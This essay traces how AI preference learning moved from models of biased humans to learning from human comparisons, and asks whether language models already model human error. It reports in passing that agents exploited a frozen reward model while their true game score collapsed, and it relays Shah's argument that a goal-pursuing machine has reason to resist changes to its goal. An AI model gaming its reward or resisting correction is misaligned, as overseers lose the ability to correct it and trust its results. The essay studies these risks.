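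Comparing clips still requires some planning from the judge. A clip of one or two seconds rarely shows the final outcome, so the judge often has to guess where the behaviour is leading. The judges who rewarded progress towards overtaking in *Enduro* were making a forecast, which turned out to be a good one. In a game like chess, an inexperienced judge might prefer a clip in which a player captures a piece but walks into a trap. The method therefore keeps out of the data the planning errors people make when they carry out a task themselves, but a judge can still misjudge what they are watching.

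### The one-line human

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for a 10% chance of a random answer changes the predicted probability to

$$P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05$$

Half of the random answers would favour each clip, hence the 0.05. This small change limits the effect of a careless answer. Suppose one clip scores 10 points more than the other and the judge presses the wrong button. Under the plain rule, the loss is about 10, as much as the combined loss from nearly 80 correct answers in the earlier example with a gap of 2. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed about 3, however large the gap. The researchers found in early experiments that their modifications to the plain rule helped. But they did not test this one separately when they later removed parts of the system one at a time, so we do not know how much it mattered.

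Their footnote on discounting shows that they also knew a richer model could be added at the judge's discount function, which $k$ describes in Evans and colleagues' model.

One could therefore argue that the field simplified its model of human error rather than abandoning it. Jeon and colleagues do not make this historical claim, but their framework supports it. They treat the softmax rule as a substantive assumption about people and derive it. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice would fit this, and the softmax rule is the one with the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions.

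For example, if two options differ in value by 1, an average loss of 0.27 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and a loss of 0.05 to $\beta = 3$. This is a good reason to use the rule when we know nothing about the mistakes someone makes, but a weaker one in the smoker's case, because we know something about his mistakes that the rule doesn't use.

Jeon and colleagues also use facts about human psychology to describe the options a person is choosing between. Experiments have found that people who reward or punish a machine judge it against their expectations. A reward therefore shows only that the machine did better than the person expected, not that it did well in absolute terms. The framework treats the reward as a choice of what the machine did over what the person expected it to do. A program that took such feedback literally could misread it badly, but correcting the mistake doesn't require a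 model of a biased planner.

The framework can combine several kinds of feedback, using a separate value of $\beta$ for each. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. The framework is still much simpler than the 2015 models. It can represent a person who is more reliable when comparing clips than when giving demonstrations, but not one who gives in to temptation. Whether it counts as a simplified model of bias or no model at all is partly a matter of definition, but unlike the 2015 models, it cannot represent a mistake that people make more often than not.

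### When softmax is good enough

In his interview with Shah, Filan suggested that human biases are so varied that the best response might be to assume as little as possible about them. Shah pointed out that the rule with the fewest assumptions is that people act completely at random, in which case nothing could be learned from their behaviour about what they want. He defended the softmax rule only as a reasonable compromise.

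Even so, he expected that a program using the rule would, at the very least, need more data than one that knew the person's biases. It would probably also learn the wrong reward function if the person's mistakes were systematic, as the smoker's are.

Shah's example was someone who eats cake but also wants to live a long time. Filan objected that eating cake is compatible with wanting to live, and that the same person probably wears a seatbelt. Shah replied that a program that assumed perfect rationality would infer from this behaviour that people dislike violent accidents but "don't mind dying of whatever it is that cake causes", not that they value long lives. Such a program can always explain inconsistent behaviour by attributing a more detailed set of wants to the person.

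Shah probably accepted these drawbacks partly because he expected watching people to play only a small part in learning what they want. He and Filan discussed an AI system asked to design a city. Shah imagined that it would read books on city design, study earlier planners, survey the future residents and keep checking its plans with the person who had asked for the city. He expected much less than a fifth of its work to involve watching people attempt the task and inferring their goal. An error in the model of human behaviour matters less if the person can look at the plan and object to it.

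The softmax rule is also easier to defend for comparisons than for everyday behaviour. Suppose a judge picks the better of two clips only 60% of the time. Over 1,000 answers to the same question, the better clip would win about 600 times, and the reward network would rank the two correctly. Random errors mean that more answers are needed, but they do not reverse the ranking. If the judge picked the better clip 40% of the time, though, more answers would only reinforce the wrong ranking. The claim that softmax is good enough therefore depends on judges being right more often than wrong on the questions that matter.

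### From video games to language

By the end of 2018, learning from comparisons had become the basis of a research agenda. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model would learn the goal from human feedback, and an agent would learn to achieve it through reinforcement learning. For tasks too complex for a person to judge alone, they suggested training AI assistants to help with the evaluation. Someone judging a machine-written novel, for example, could have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar.

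Their objections to IRL show how the explanations for the change overlapped. They cite Evans and his co-authors for relaxing the assumption that people are rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann for the proof that the general problem cannot be solved. They also object that behaviour is an inefficient way to communicate. Asking a machine for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days and hoping the machine will notice. This objection would apply even if people were perfectly rational, so no model of bias could resolve it.

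The agenda had no major experiment of its own. Its main evidence was a 2018 study of nine Atari games. The learned reward followed the true score closely in some games and poorly in others, including *Breakout* and *Private Eye*. When the researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent's score from the model rose while its score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues considered this kind of exploitation of the reward model perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and proposed to address it mainly through better feedback and more robust reward models.

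Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They asked judges to pick the best of four possible continuations of a text. They offered four to make better use of the time judges spent reading the opening. With 5,000 of these judgements about style, they trained a model whose writing people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 judgements instead made no clear difference. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, so it did not have to learn English from the judgements.

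A reward model that has seen so few examples is easy to exploit with strange text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the opening, $y$ is the continuation, $\rho$ is the original language model and $\pi$ is the one in training. The penalty grows as $\pi$ makes a text more probable than $\rho$ does, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

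On questions about whether a text was positive in tone, the judges in this experiment agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The training still worked, which is good evidence that the method can tolerate a great deal of noise. The results were less encouraging for summaries. After 60,000 judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original, possibly because some judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

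The researchers responded to this problem by trying to reduce their judges' errors while collecting the data, and kept their mathematical model of the judges simple. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. That agreement rose to 77%, about the same as the researchers' 73% agreement with one another, although these figures are for choices between two summaries, not four. Their loss function was the plain two-option rule, without the 10% allowance from 2017.

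Learning from comparisons also produced much better summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. This is probably the clearest evidence for the explanation from success, because it compares learning from judgements with learning from examples on the same task. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

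Ouyang and colleagues then moved from one task to the wide range of instructions that people gave GPT-3. Judges preferred the outputs of their largest model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received a few examples of what to do. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures do not isolate the effect of comparisons, because the new models had also trained on demonstrations written by people. But the distinction hardly mattered to a company choosing how to improve a product, because training on the work of a few dozen people had improved the outputs more than a hundredfold increase in size.

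None of these experiments compared the one-line rule with a structured bias model. Rapid progress was possible without that comparison, and each success gave the next group a working method to copy. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The method's loss function still comes from the same one-line rule, Bradley–Terry.

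## How the move to assistants changed the problem

When someone asks an assistant to summarise a report, they have already said what they want. The assistant does not have to infer it from months of behaviour that may reflect weakness of will. It has to write a good summary, and a judge can read that summary and compare it with another. Models of biased agents may have fallen out of use because researchers stopped trying to work out what people value from their biased behaviour, as those models did.

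The table compares the two problems, using the 2015 models and the assistant that Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022.

| | Models of biased agents | Assistant trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | The person whose wants are in question, by going about their life | Hired judges, who compare answers to other people's requests |
| What the program infers | Lasting wants, along with false beliefs and failings | Which answer a judge will prefer |
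| Time span | Days or years | One request and its answer |
| How researchers check success | Against other people's reading of the same behaviour | By asking people whether they prefer the new answers |

The left-hand column describes a goal more than a result, since Evans and his co-authors only inferred which restaurants invented people preferred. Still, who supplies the data matters a great deal for bias. All our evidence about what Fred the smoker wants comes from Fred himself, so his cravings distort it. A hired judge may be careless, but their own craving for cigarettes hardly affects which summary they pick.

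### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano described these problems as two ends of a spectrum in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay for the website Arbital. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing those goals if the person died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on subgoals the person would never have chosen, because it expects them to lead to a better result. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It may correct the person's mistakes, but only those they would recognise as mistakes.

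Only an ambitious system needs a model of Fred's biases. It has to work out whether he really wants to smoke, because it will act on the answer for years. A narrow system would help him find a tobacco shop or quit smoking, whichever he asked for. When he asks for help with quitting, he tells the system what the 2015 program would have had to infer.

Christiano's impression was that researchers interested in safety mostly had ambitious value learning in mind, while those with practical aims thought about the narrow version. He believed most practitioners did not regard the ambitious version even as a long-term goal. It would require answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. He doubted that people wanted any single thing in many of these cases. The narrow version avoids most of these problems because,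 where our preferences are unclear, we can be satisfied with a system that does at least as well as a person would.

He also saw why narrow learning might seem inadequate. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than ours, and we will eventually want to use them, although they go far beyond correcting errors we can easily recognise. He replied that people have short-term goals that protect their long-term ones, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A machine that learned these goals could use its full ability to pursue them and leave the larger questions to its users.

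This reply works only if the machine learns a robust idea of "meaningful control", which is demanding. But it gave researchers a reason to think that building useful assistants might also advance safety. Christiano thought that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss the narrow problem as unrelated to their own.

### Why Shah changed direction

Shah began with the ambitious problem. He told Filan that when he started his paper on learning biases, he assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. IRL seemed a natural way to find it.

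By December 2018, a little over a year after entering the field, Shah had abandoned this plan. He gave his reasons in an interview, Perry's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). His research on biases had left him thinking that the problem was very hard. He also had an objection that would apply even if a program could infer people's goals as well as other people can.

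People form their values in the world they know, and those values may not suit a very different one. Shah's example was a future in which people can copy themselves as software. Under one vote per person, a single voter could then decide an election by making millions of copies. Most of us would want to reconsider what equality requires, but a machine that permanently pursued the values it had inferred from us today would keep applying our present idea of equal votes.

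Shah saw two difficulties with updating the inferred values as people change their minds. A machine pursuing its current goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. It may also have started something irreversible before the update arrives.

A perfect model of hyperbolic discounting would not resolve either objection, because even a person with no self-control problems would be unprepared for a world of copied voters. Shah acknowledged that one could call this lack of foresight a bias too. But nobody could write that bias into a planner, since we do not yet know what we would conclude. Shah had studied biases in order to infer values once and then optimise them, and he gave up that goal. This is good evidence, at least in his case, for the explanation that the task changed.

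He still considered IRL useful in the short term. A household robot has to respect many preferences that nobody would think to list, such as not breaking vases, and it could learn some of them by watching people.

Two years later, Shah guessed that watching people would make up much less than a fifth of an AI system's work in designing a city. In the same conversation, Filan pointed out that nobody gets good video-conferencing software by first demonstrating how to relay sound and pictures very quickly. Shah agreed that people do not mainly communicate tasks by demonstration. He thought his own technique was more like a "magic camera" that follows someone through their day, which would reveal little about what makes a good city.

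His example of how an assistant should work came from his newsletter. He had told two people who helped him publish it that he would like a nicer design. They sent him plans from time to time, he approved them, and eventually they redesigned the newsletter. They worked from a vague request and gave him a few chances to object, and they didn't need a theory of his biases.

This picture still includes inference about what people want. Shah thought that assistance games captured much of what it means to be helpful. In these mathematical models, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. It therefore has a reason to learn from what the person does, and to ask questions when they become relevant instead of asking about every possible situation at the start. The fraction he gave Filan shows how one leading researcher on learned biases had come to see the problem,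 but it was a guess about an imagined system, made before assistants of this kind were in wide use.

### What Evans and Stuhlmüller did next

Evans was already working on other ways to learn from people before comparisons had their first big success. In slides from January 2017, Evans lists three ways to specify what a reinforcement learning agent should do. Its designers can write a reward function by hand, the agent can learn from demonstrations, or a person can supply rewards while the agent learns. IRL with biased agents is a form of learning from demonstrations, but much of the talk is about the third approach.

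The difficulty there is the cost of a person's time. The agent decides at each step whether to ask what reward it has earned, and every question has a cost $c$. Its aim is to maximise

$$\sum_t \left(R_t - c\,q_t\right)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $q_t$ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it does not. As an invented example, suppose one of two buttons always earns 1, the other earns nothing, and the agent will press a button ten times. If it never asks, it can only guess, and it expects to earn 5. If it asks about its first press, it then knows which button is better and expects to earn $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$, less the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.5.

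This formula treats the person's answers as correct and covers only how many the agent needs. The publication list in Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that Jan Leike was one of his collaborators on the problem. Leike later worked with Christiano on learning from comparisons, where the same shortage of human time shaped the method.

The slides also describe a method in which a person watches an agent in training and blocks catastrophic actions before they happen. A classifier learns from these interventions which actions to block, and eventually takes over from the person. Evans and Stuhlmüller published work on this method with two colleagues in July 2017, a month after the paper on comparisons. The method required the person to recognise a disaster, but it didn't require a model of how the person plans.

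Their next project came closer to the old question. In Evans's late-2017 talk *Predicting Slow Judgment*, an agent such as a personal assistant takes the action a person would most approve of after long thought, perhaps five days. The 2015 models were meant to infer the preferences behind hasty or tempted behaviour. In the new project, the researchers would collect some of people's careful judgments and train a program to predict such judgments in new cases.

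Careful judgments take a long time to make, so the plan was to collect a few of them along with many quick ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, and participants could search the web to answer them. For the calculations, participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to reach a final answer.

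The researchers acknowledge that the dataset was disappointing. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected. They also found it hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise, so an algorithm could not learn much about one person from others who answered similarly. The questions had factual answers, which made accuracy easy to check, but the researchers left the harder case of preferences for later. Still, the project showed that quick judgments were much easier to collect than considered ones. Evans had warned in the slides that a system trained on easily collected signals might do well at first and then diverge from what people would approve of on reflection.

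By this time, Evans and Stuhlmüller had also begun working on factored cognition, their term for breaking reasoning into small steps. Evans's CV lists a grant called "Inferring Human Values" for 2015 to 2018 and a \$225,000 grant for factored cognition for 2018 to 2021.

The abstract for the new grant, in Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), gives a reason for the change. It describes existing approaches, including reinforcement learning and IRL, as "arguably not safely scalable", because an agent may stop serving human interests once it has more cognitive resources than its overseer. The proposed alternative was Christiano's method of iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to the current AI system. The developers then train a faster system to predict the answers that the person and the AI reach together. That system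 helps the person in the next round, so the overseer should always remain more capable than the system it oversees.

Nobody could test this properly with the AI of 2018, so the project used people in place of the AI helpers. Evans told Davey it was unclear how widely the approach would work, since people often rely on intuition that they cannot break into steps.

The abstract's argument explains why Evans and Stuhlmüller moved on from biased-agent IRL, but not why anyone would move to deep reward models. A reward model trained on the judgments of an unaided person has the same weakness, because that person may be unable to evaluate the work of a much more capable system. Evans and Stuhlmüller wanted to strengthen human judgment before training machines on it, and Stuhlmüller founded a non-profit, Ought, for this purpose. Open Philanthropy, which funded Ought, said it would study how to organise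 the thinking of people and machine-learning systems so that the combination stayed aligned with human interests.

Both researchers later worked on language models. By July 2023, Ought was building a research assistant called Elicit, according to Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023). On his website, Evans lists TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that tests whether models such as GPT-3 repeat common human misconceptions, on which the larger models did worse. His more recent work concerns deception in AI systems and how training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in general.

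The documented reasons concern only the move from IRL to amplification, and the website does not explain why Evans turned to language models. A plausible guess is that they had become the most capable systems available and were easy to experiment on. There is also some continuity, since he went from modelling people with false beliefs to testing systems that had absorbed false claims from people.

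### Feedback without a human judge

Human comparisons have since lost part of their role too. In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and is trained on the revisions. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human judgments about harm in training a reward model. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

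People write the principles but no longer have to read every pair of answers. A developer who thinks judges are too easily swayed by confident answers can correct for this by adding a principle in ordinary language, without estimating how strong the effect is. This works only if the developer knows about the error and the model applies the principle sensibly.

When a program can check a model's answers, no person has to judge them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and the right format. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with the known solution, and for programming it ran the code against tests. No person scored the answers, so there was no human bias to model during this training, though someone still has to choose the problems and write the tests.

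R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but it mixed languages and its answers were hard to read. DeepSeek added further training stages for the released model, R1, including one in which reward models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to open-ended requests. Lambert's textbook likewise describes preference training in the field as one part of a longer process. Human preferences therefore still matter for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can test.

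It is less certain how much human data this requires. A reward model can learn from another model's comparisons, so using one does not prove that people supplied the judgments. Counting the comparisons would not show how much they matter either, because a small amount of training at the end can change the style of every answer. DeepSeek's report does show that a laboratory could train advanced reasoning mostly without human preferences and still want a model of those preferences for everything else.

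### Did the task change first, or the method?

If researchers had turned to assistants first and then looked for a suitable method, the new task would explain why they no longer needed models of bias. But they may already have been using comparisons, and chosen tasks that came in short pieces because comparisons worked well on short pieces of behaviour.

Christiano's recollections in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* support the idea that the aim came first. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and to train the system to produce actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with writing down a formal human utility function. He also planned to apply the method to language soon after the 2017 experiments. He and a colleague built a prototype that year with an older type of neural network, but it did not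 look promising enough to pursue. The published work on language models followed in 2019, once better models were available.

The video games were therefore a step towards a task Christiano already had in mind. This is one person's account, written years later to defend his own work. But it fits what he wrote about narrow value learning, and Shah's reasons in 2018 were also about the goal. Shah did not mention how well comparisons worked.

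The same recollections show that the available methods influenced which tasks researchers took up. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. His group's results made the approach look affordable, and other researchers could then take up tasks that depended on it. The failed dataset of slow judgments shows the same influence. Evans and Stuhlmüller had chosen a task that mattered to them, but the data were hard to collect and the available algorithms could do little with them. Checkable rewards have similarly favoured mathematics and programming over advice about how to live.

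The two influences probably reinforced each other. Researchers interested in narrow tasks found a simple model of the judge acceptable, and success with that model drew more people to narrow tasks. This could have happened without any researcher deciding that human bias was unimportant.

Christiano thought that others would have developed learning from comparisons anyway, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would still have turned to language models after GPT-3. He also guessed that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. A commenter disputed this, arguing that training on human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. If Christiano was right, the move to assistants did more than the use of comparisons to make bias models unnecessary, because an assistant that imitates well-written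 answers doesn't need a model of human bias either, as long as its developers can choose good examples.

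## Whether language models already contain a model of human bias

The 2015 program could allow for temptation only because somebody had written it in. A language model trains on novels, advice columns, court reports and psychology textbooks, in which people constantly explain one another's mistakes. It will predict the next sentence of a letter from a smoker trying to quit better if it has learned that people do things they regret, and how they talk about it afterwards. This gives it an implicit human model, meaning knowledge of how people think and err that nobody wrote in.

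The claim extends to reward models because developers usually start them from a language model, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. Whatever the language model has learned about people should carry over, so comparisons would only have to draw out knowledge that the network already contains. A hand-written list of biases would be a poor substitute, because the network could also have learned details such as anchoring being stronger for chocolate than for wine.

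There is good evidence that reward models inherit a lot from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary. The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data, and the Llama version gave its top score to "Freedom" while the Gemma version gave its top score to "Love".

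Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the families narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the gap, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had used 5,000 comparisons for their work on style.

However, these reward models inherited a leaning towards certain values, which is different from knowledge of the mistakes people make. The two families also leaned in different directions, so at least one of them had not simply learned from its training text what people want.

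### Predicting, naming and correcting

Knowing about human error can mean several things. Horter and colleagues use a famous example, the Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

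A network can predict that most people will choose the second answer, and label that answer a conjunction fallacy, without correcting for the bias. To correct for it, the network has to infer what the person would have said without the mistake, or what they want.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. A bookmaker may know that customers bet too much on long shots without knowing why. A psychology student may be able to define hyperbolic discounting but be unable to tell whether a friend who skips the gym is giving in to laziness or never liked exercise. Evans and his co-authors built models that predicted behaviour and named biases, but their purpose was to correct for bias. A language model makes those models unnecessary only if it can also make that correction.

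### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious test of prediction is a system called Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues first described in *Centaur* (2024) and then published in Nature in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each participant's next choice. They left the original network unchanged and added new parameters equal to only 0.15% of its size.

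The researchers scored each system by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on people whose data was not used to train it, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56, or 57%. Centaur scored better than these models in all but one experiment. The researchers also tested it on experiments that differed from those in its training data.

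| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The Llama column is the most relevant to the claim about language models. After training on text alone, Llama did slightly worse than the psychologists' models on familiar experiments, and it overtook them only after training on millions of recorded choices. The text must have contributed something, since a small addition to the network was enough to produce this improvement. But if Llama had already contained a detailed account of how people err, it should have gained less from the recorded choices.

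Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than it sounds, because the network sees all of that person's earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. Suppose a player chooses the first machine 55 times, notices the change and chooses the second 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, even though it would never switch machines if it played the game by itself.

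Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play, so that its input contained its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In some runs it never adapted after the odds changed. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately but played more like the simulated learner that the researchers used for comparison. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the right one.

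The two groups disagree about one task, in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people did, while Namazova and colleagues found that its play did not change with the number of rounds the way people's does. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. Binz's group estimated how much a chance to learn influenced each choice, and Namazova's counted how often the choices were the best available.

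To infer what someone wants from a route like Beth's, an observer has to work out what a person with particular wants and failings would do from start to finish. A system that can only continue someone else's record cannot do this reliably.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task description. They took the four tasks on which it fitted people best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, or removed everything except the participants' choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two tasks when given only the choices.

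The instruction to answer "J" is a questionable test, because the rest of the text showed people choosing other answers, and a good predictor of people should ignore an instruction that they ignored. The result with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about what people were choosing between and must have relied on patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But every change made Centaur's predictions worse, so it does use the description to some extent. Liu and Ding do not reject the general approach.

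Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. The lack of a mechanism need not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but it matters to someone who wants to separate temptation from taste, because the two differ in what produced the choice.

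*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later system, GeCCo, that does supply mechanisms. GeCCo uses a language model with no extra training to write theories of how people decide, as computer programs with adjustable parameters. These programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best hand-written models. This is probably better evidence than Centaur that language models contain usable knowledge about human decisions. It also suggests that language models could draft future models of bias that researchers can still read and check.

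### How rational people look to a language model

Centaur learned from millions of human choices. In 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested ordinary language models for *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025). They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict people's choices on 9,831 problems. Each problem offered two gambles, such as \$5 for certain or an even chance of \$10, and at least 15 people had answered it.

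Someone who wanted the most money on average would always take the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people did. GPT-4 Turbo predicted people best, with a correlation of 0.64. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants had chosen.

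Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because editing removes mistakes from books and articles. If so, text is a misleading sample of human behaviour. It contains many discussions of error, but a discussion of how people misjudge gambles is much less informative than a record of thousands of people misjudging them.

The result may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced all five. But capability alone does not seem to solve the problem, since the strongest of the five made the predictions closest to expected value.

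In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer for themselves questions that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. They counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are. Answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs.

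*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) suggests that language models give rational answers in well-known strategic games because they can retrieve solutions that appear in textbooks and exam answers, while a person would have to work them out. The paper predicts that models will make mistakes in unfamiliar games, but not the same mistakes as people. Neither paper settles what a model would predict about people, however, since a model may know which mistakes people make without making them itself.

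### From choices to wants

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the language models to infer what people want from their choices, which is closer to what Evans and his co-authors tried to do. They used 47 choices from an earlier psychology study, in each of which a person picks one of several groups of sweets. Someone who takes sweet X when they could have had both A and B probably likes X a lot, while someone who had no alternative to X has revealed very little. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers used the results to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X.

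On this task, GPT-4o interprets people's choices much as other people do. With step-by-step reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking people gave. In a harder version, with electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

But people interpret these choices as though others were nearly rational. Their ranking for the sweets correlated at 0.98 with a calculation that assumes the softmax rule and applies Bayes' rule. So the implicit human model this experiment reveals is very similar to the one-line rule the field was already using. The experiment can't show how GPT-4o would interpret Beth's detour, because nothing about the sweets suggests temptation or a false belief.

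Whether this counts as success depends on whether human judgement is the right standard. The 2015 team treated it as the standard, and GPT-4o comes close to meeting it. GPT-4o may even have learned from text some of the shared assumptions about wants and mistakes that a model cannot infer from behaviour alone, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. However, people overestimate one another's rationality, so a model that agrees with them could repeat their errors.

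Language models have needed help to infer preferences from less tidy behaviour. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues report in *PREDICT* that the preferences language models infer from users' actions are often broad and generic. Their method breaks each inferred preference into parts, checks it against several examples of behaviour and revises it. It improved on existing methods by 66.2% in a simple grid world and by 41.0% in a set of text tasks.

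*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) returns to an agent choosing between restaurants, some of which may be closed. Like other recent systems for inferring goals, it uses a language model to supply the hypotheses and predictions for an explicit inference about what the agent wants. Researchers would have little reason to rebuild this explicit inference from the older approach if asking the language model directly were enough.

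### Two readings of one gambler

Predicting a person's choices perfectly might not be enough to determine how to help them. In an invented example, Carla chooses between gambles that each offer one prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. Offered either \$50 for certain or a 60% chance of \$100, she takes the \$50.

Perhaps Carla understands the odds, but each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. If a prize of $x$ dollars is worth $\sqrt{x}$ to her, a gamble that pays it with probability $p$ is worth $p\sqrt{x}$. Or perhaps every dollar matters equally to her, but she misjudges the odds and treats a probability of $p$ as $p^2$. She then acts as if the gamble were worth $p^2x$.

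| Reading of Carla | \$50 for certain | 60% chance of \$100 | Which would serve her better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar matters less | $\sqrt{50} = 7.07$ | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | The \$50 |
| She misjudges the odds | 50 | $0.36 \times 100 = 36$ | The gamble, worth 60 with the odds corrected |

The two readings agree about every gamble of this kind, because

$$p^2x = \left(p\sqrt{x}\right)^2$$

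and squaring positive numbers does not change their order. If Carla always takes the option she values more, a network could train on a million of her choices, predict the next million perfectly and still have no basis for deciding between the readings. But an assistant managing her savings should leave her cautious choices alone if the first is right, and explain the odds to her if the second is.

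Gambles with several prizes might distinguish these two readings, but the impossibility theorem means that other readings would remain possible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related problem that behaviour also leaves open how an agent thinks the world works, so several actions may remain possible when its circumstances change.

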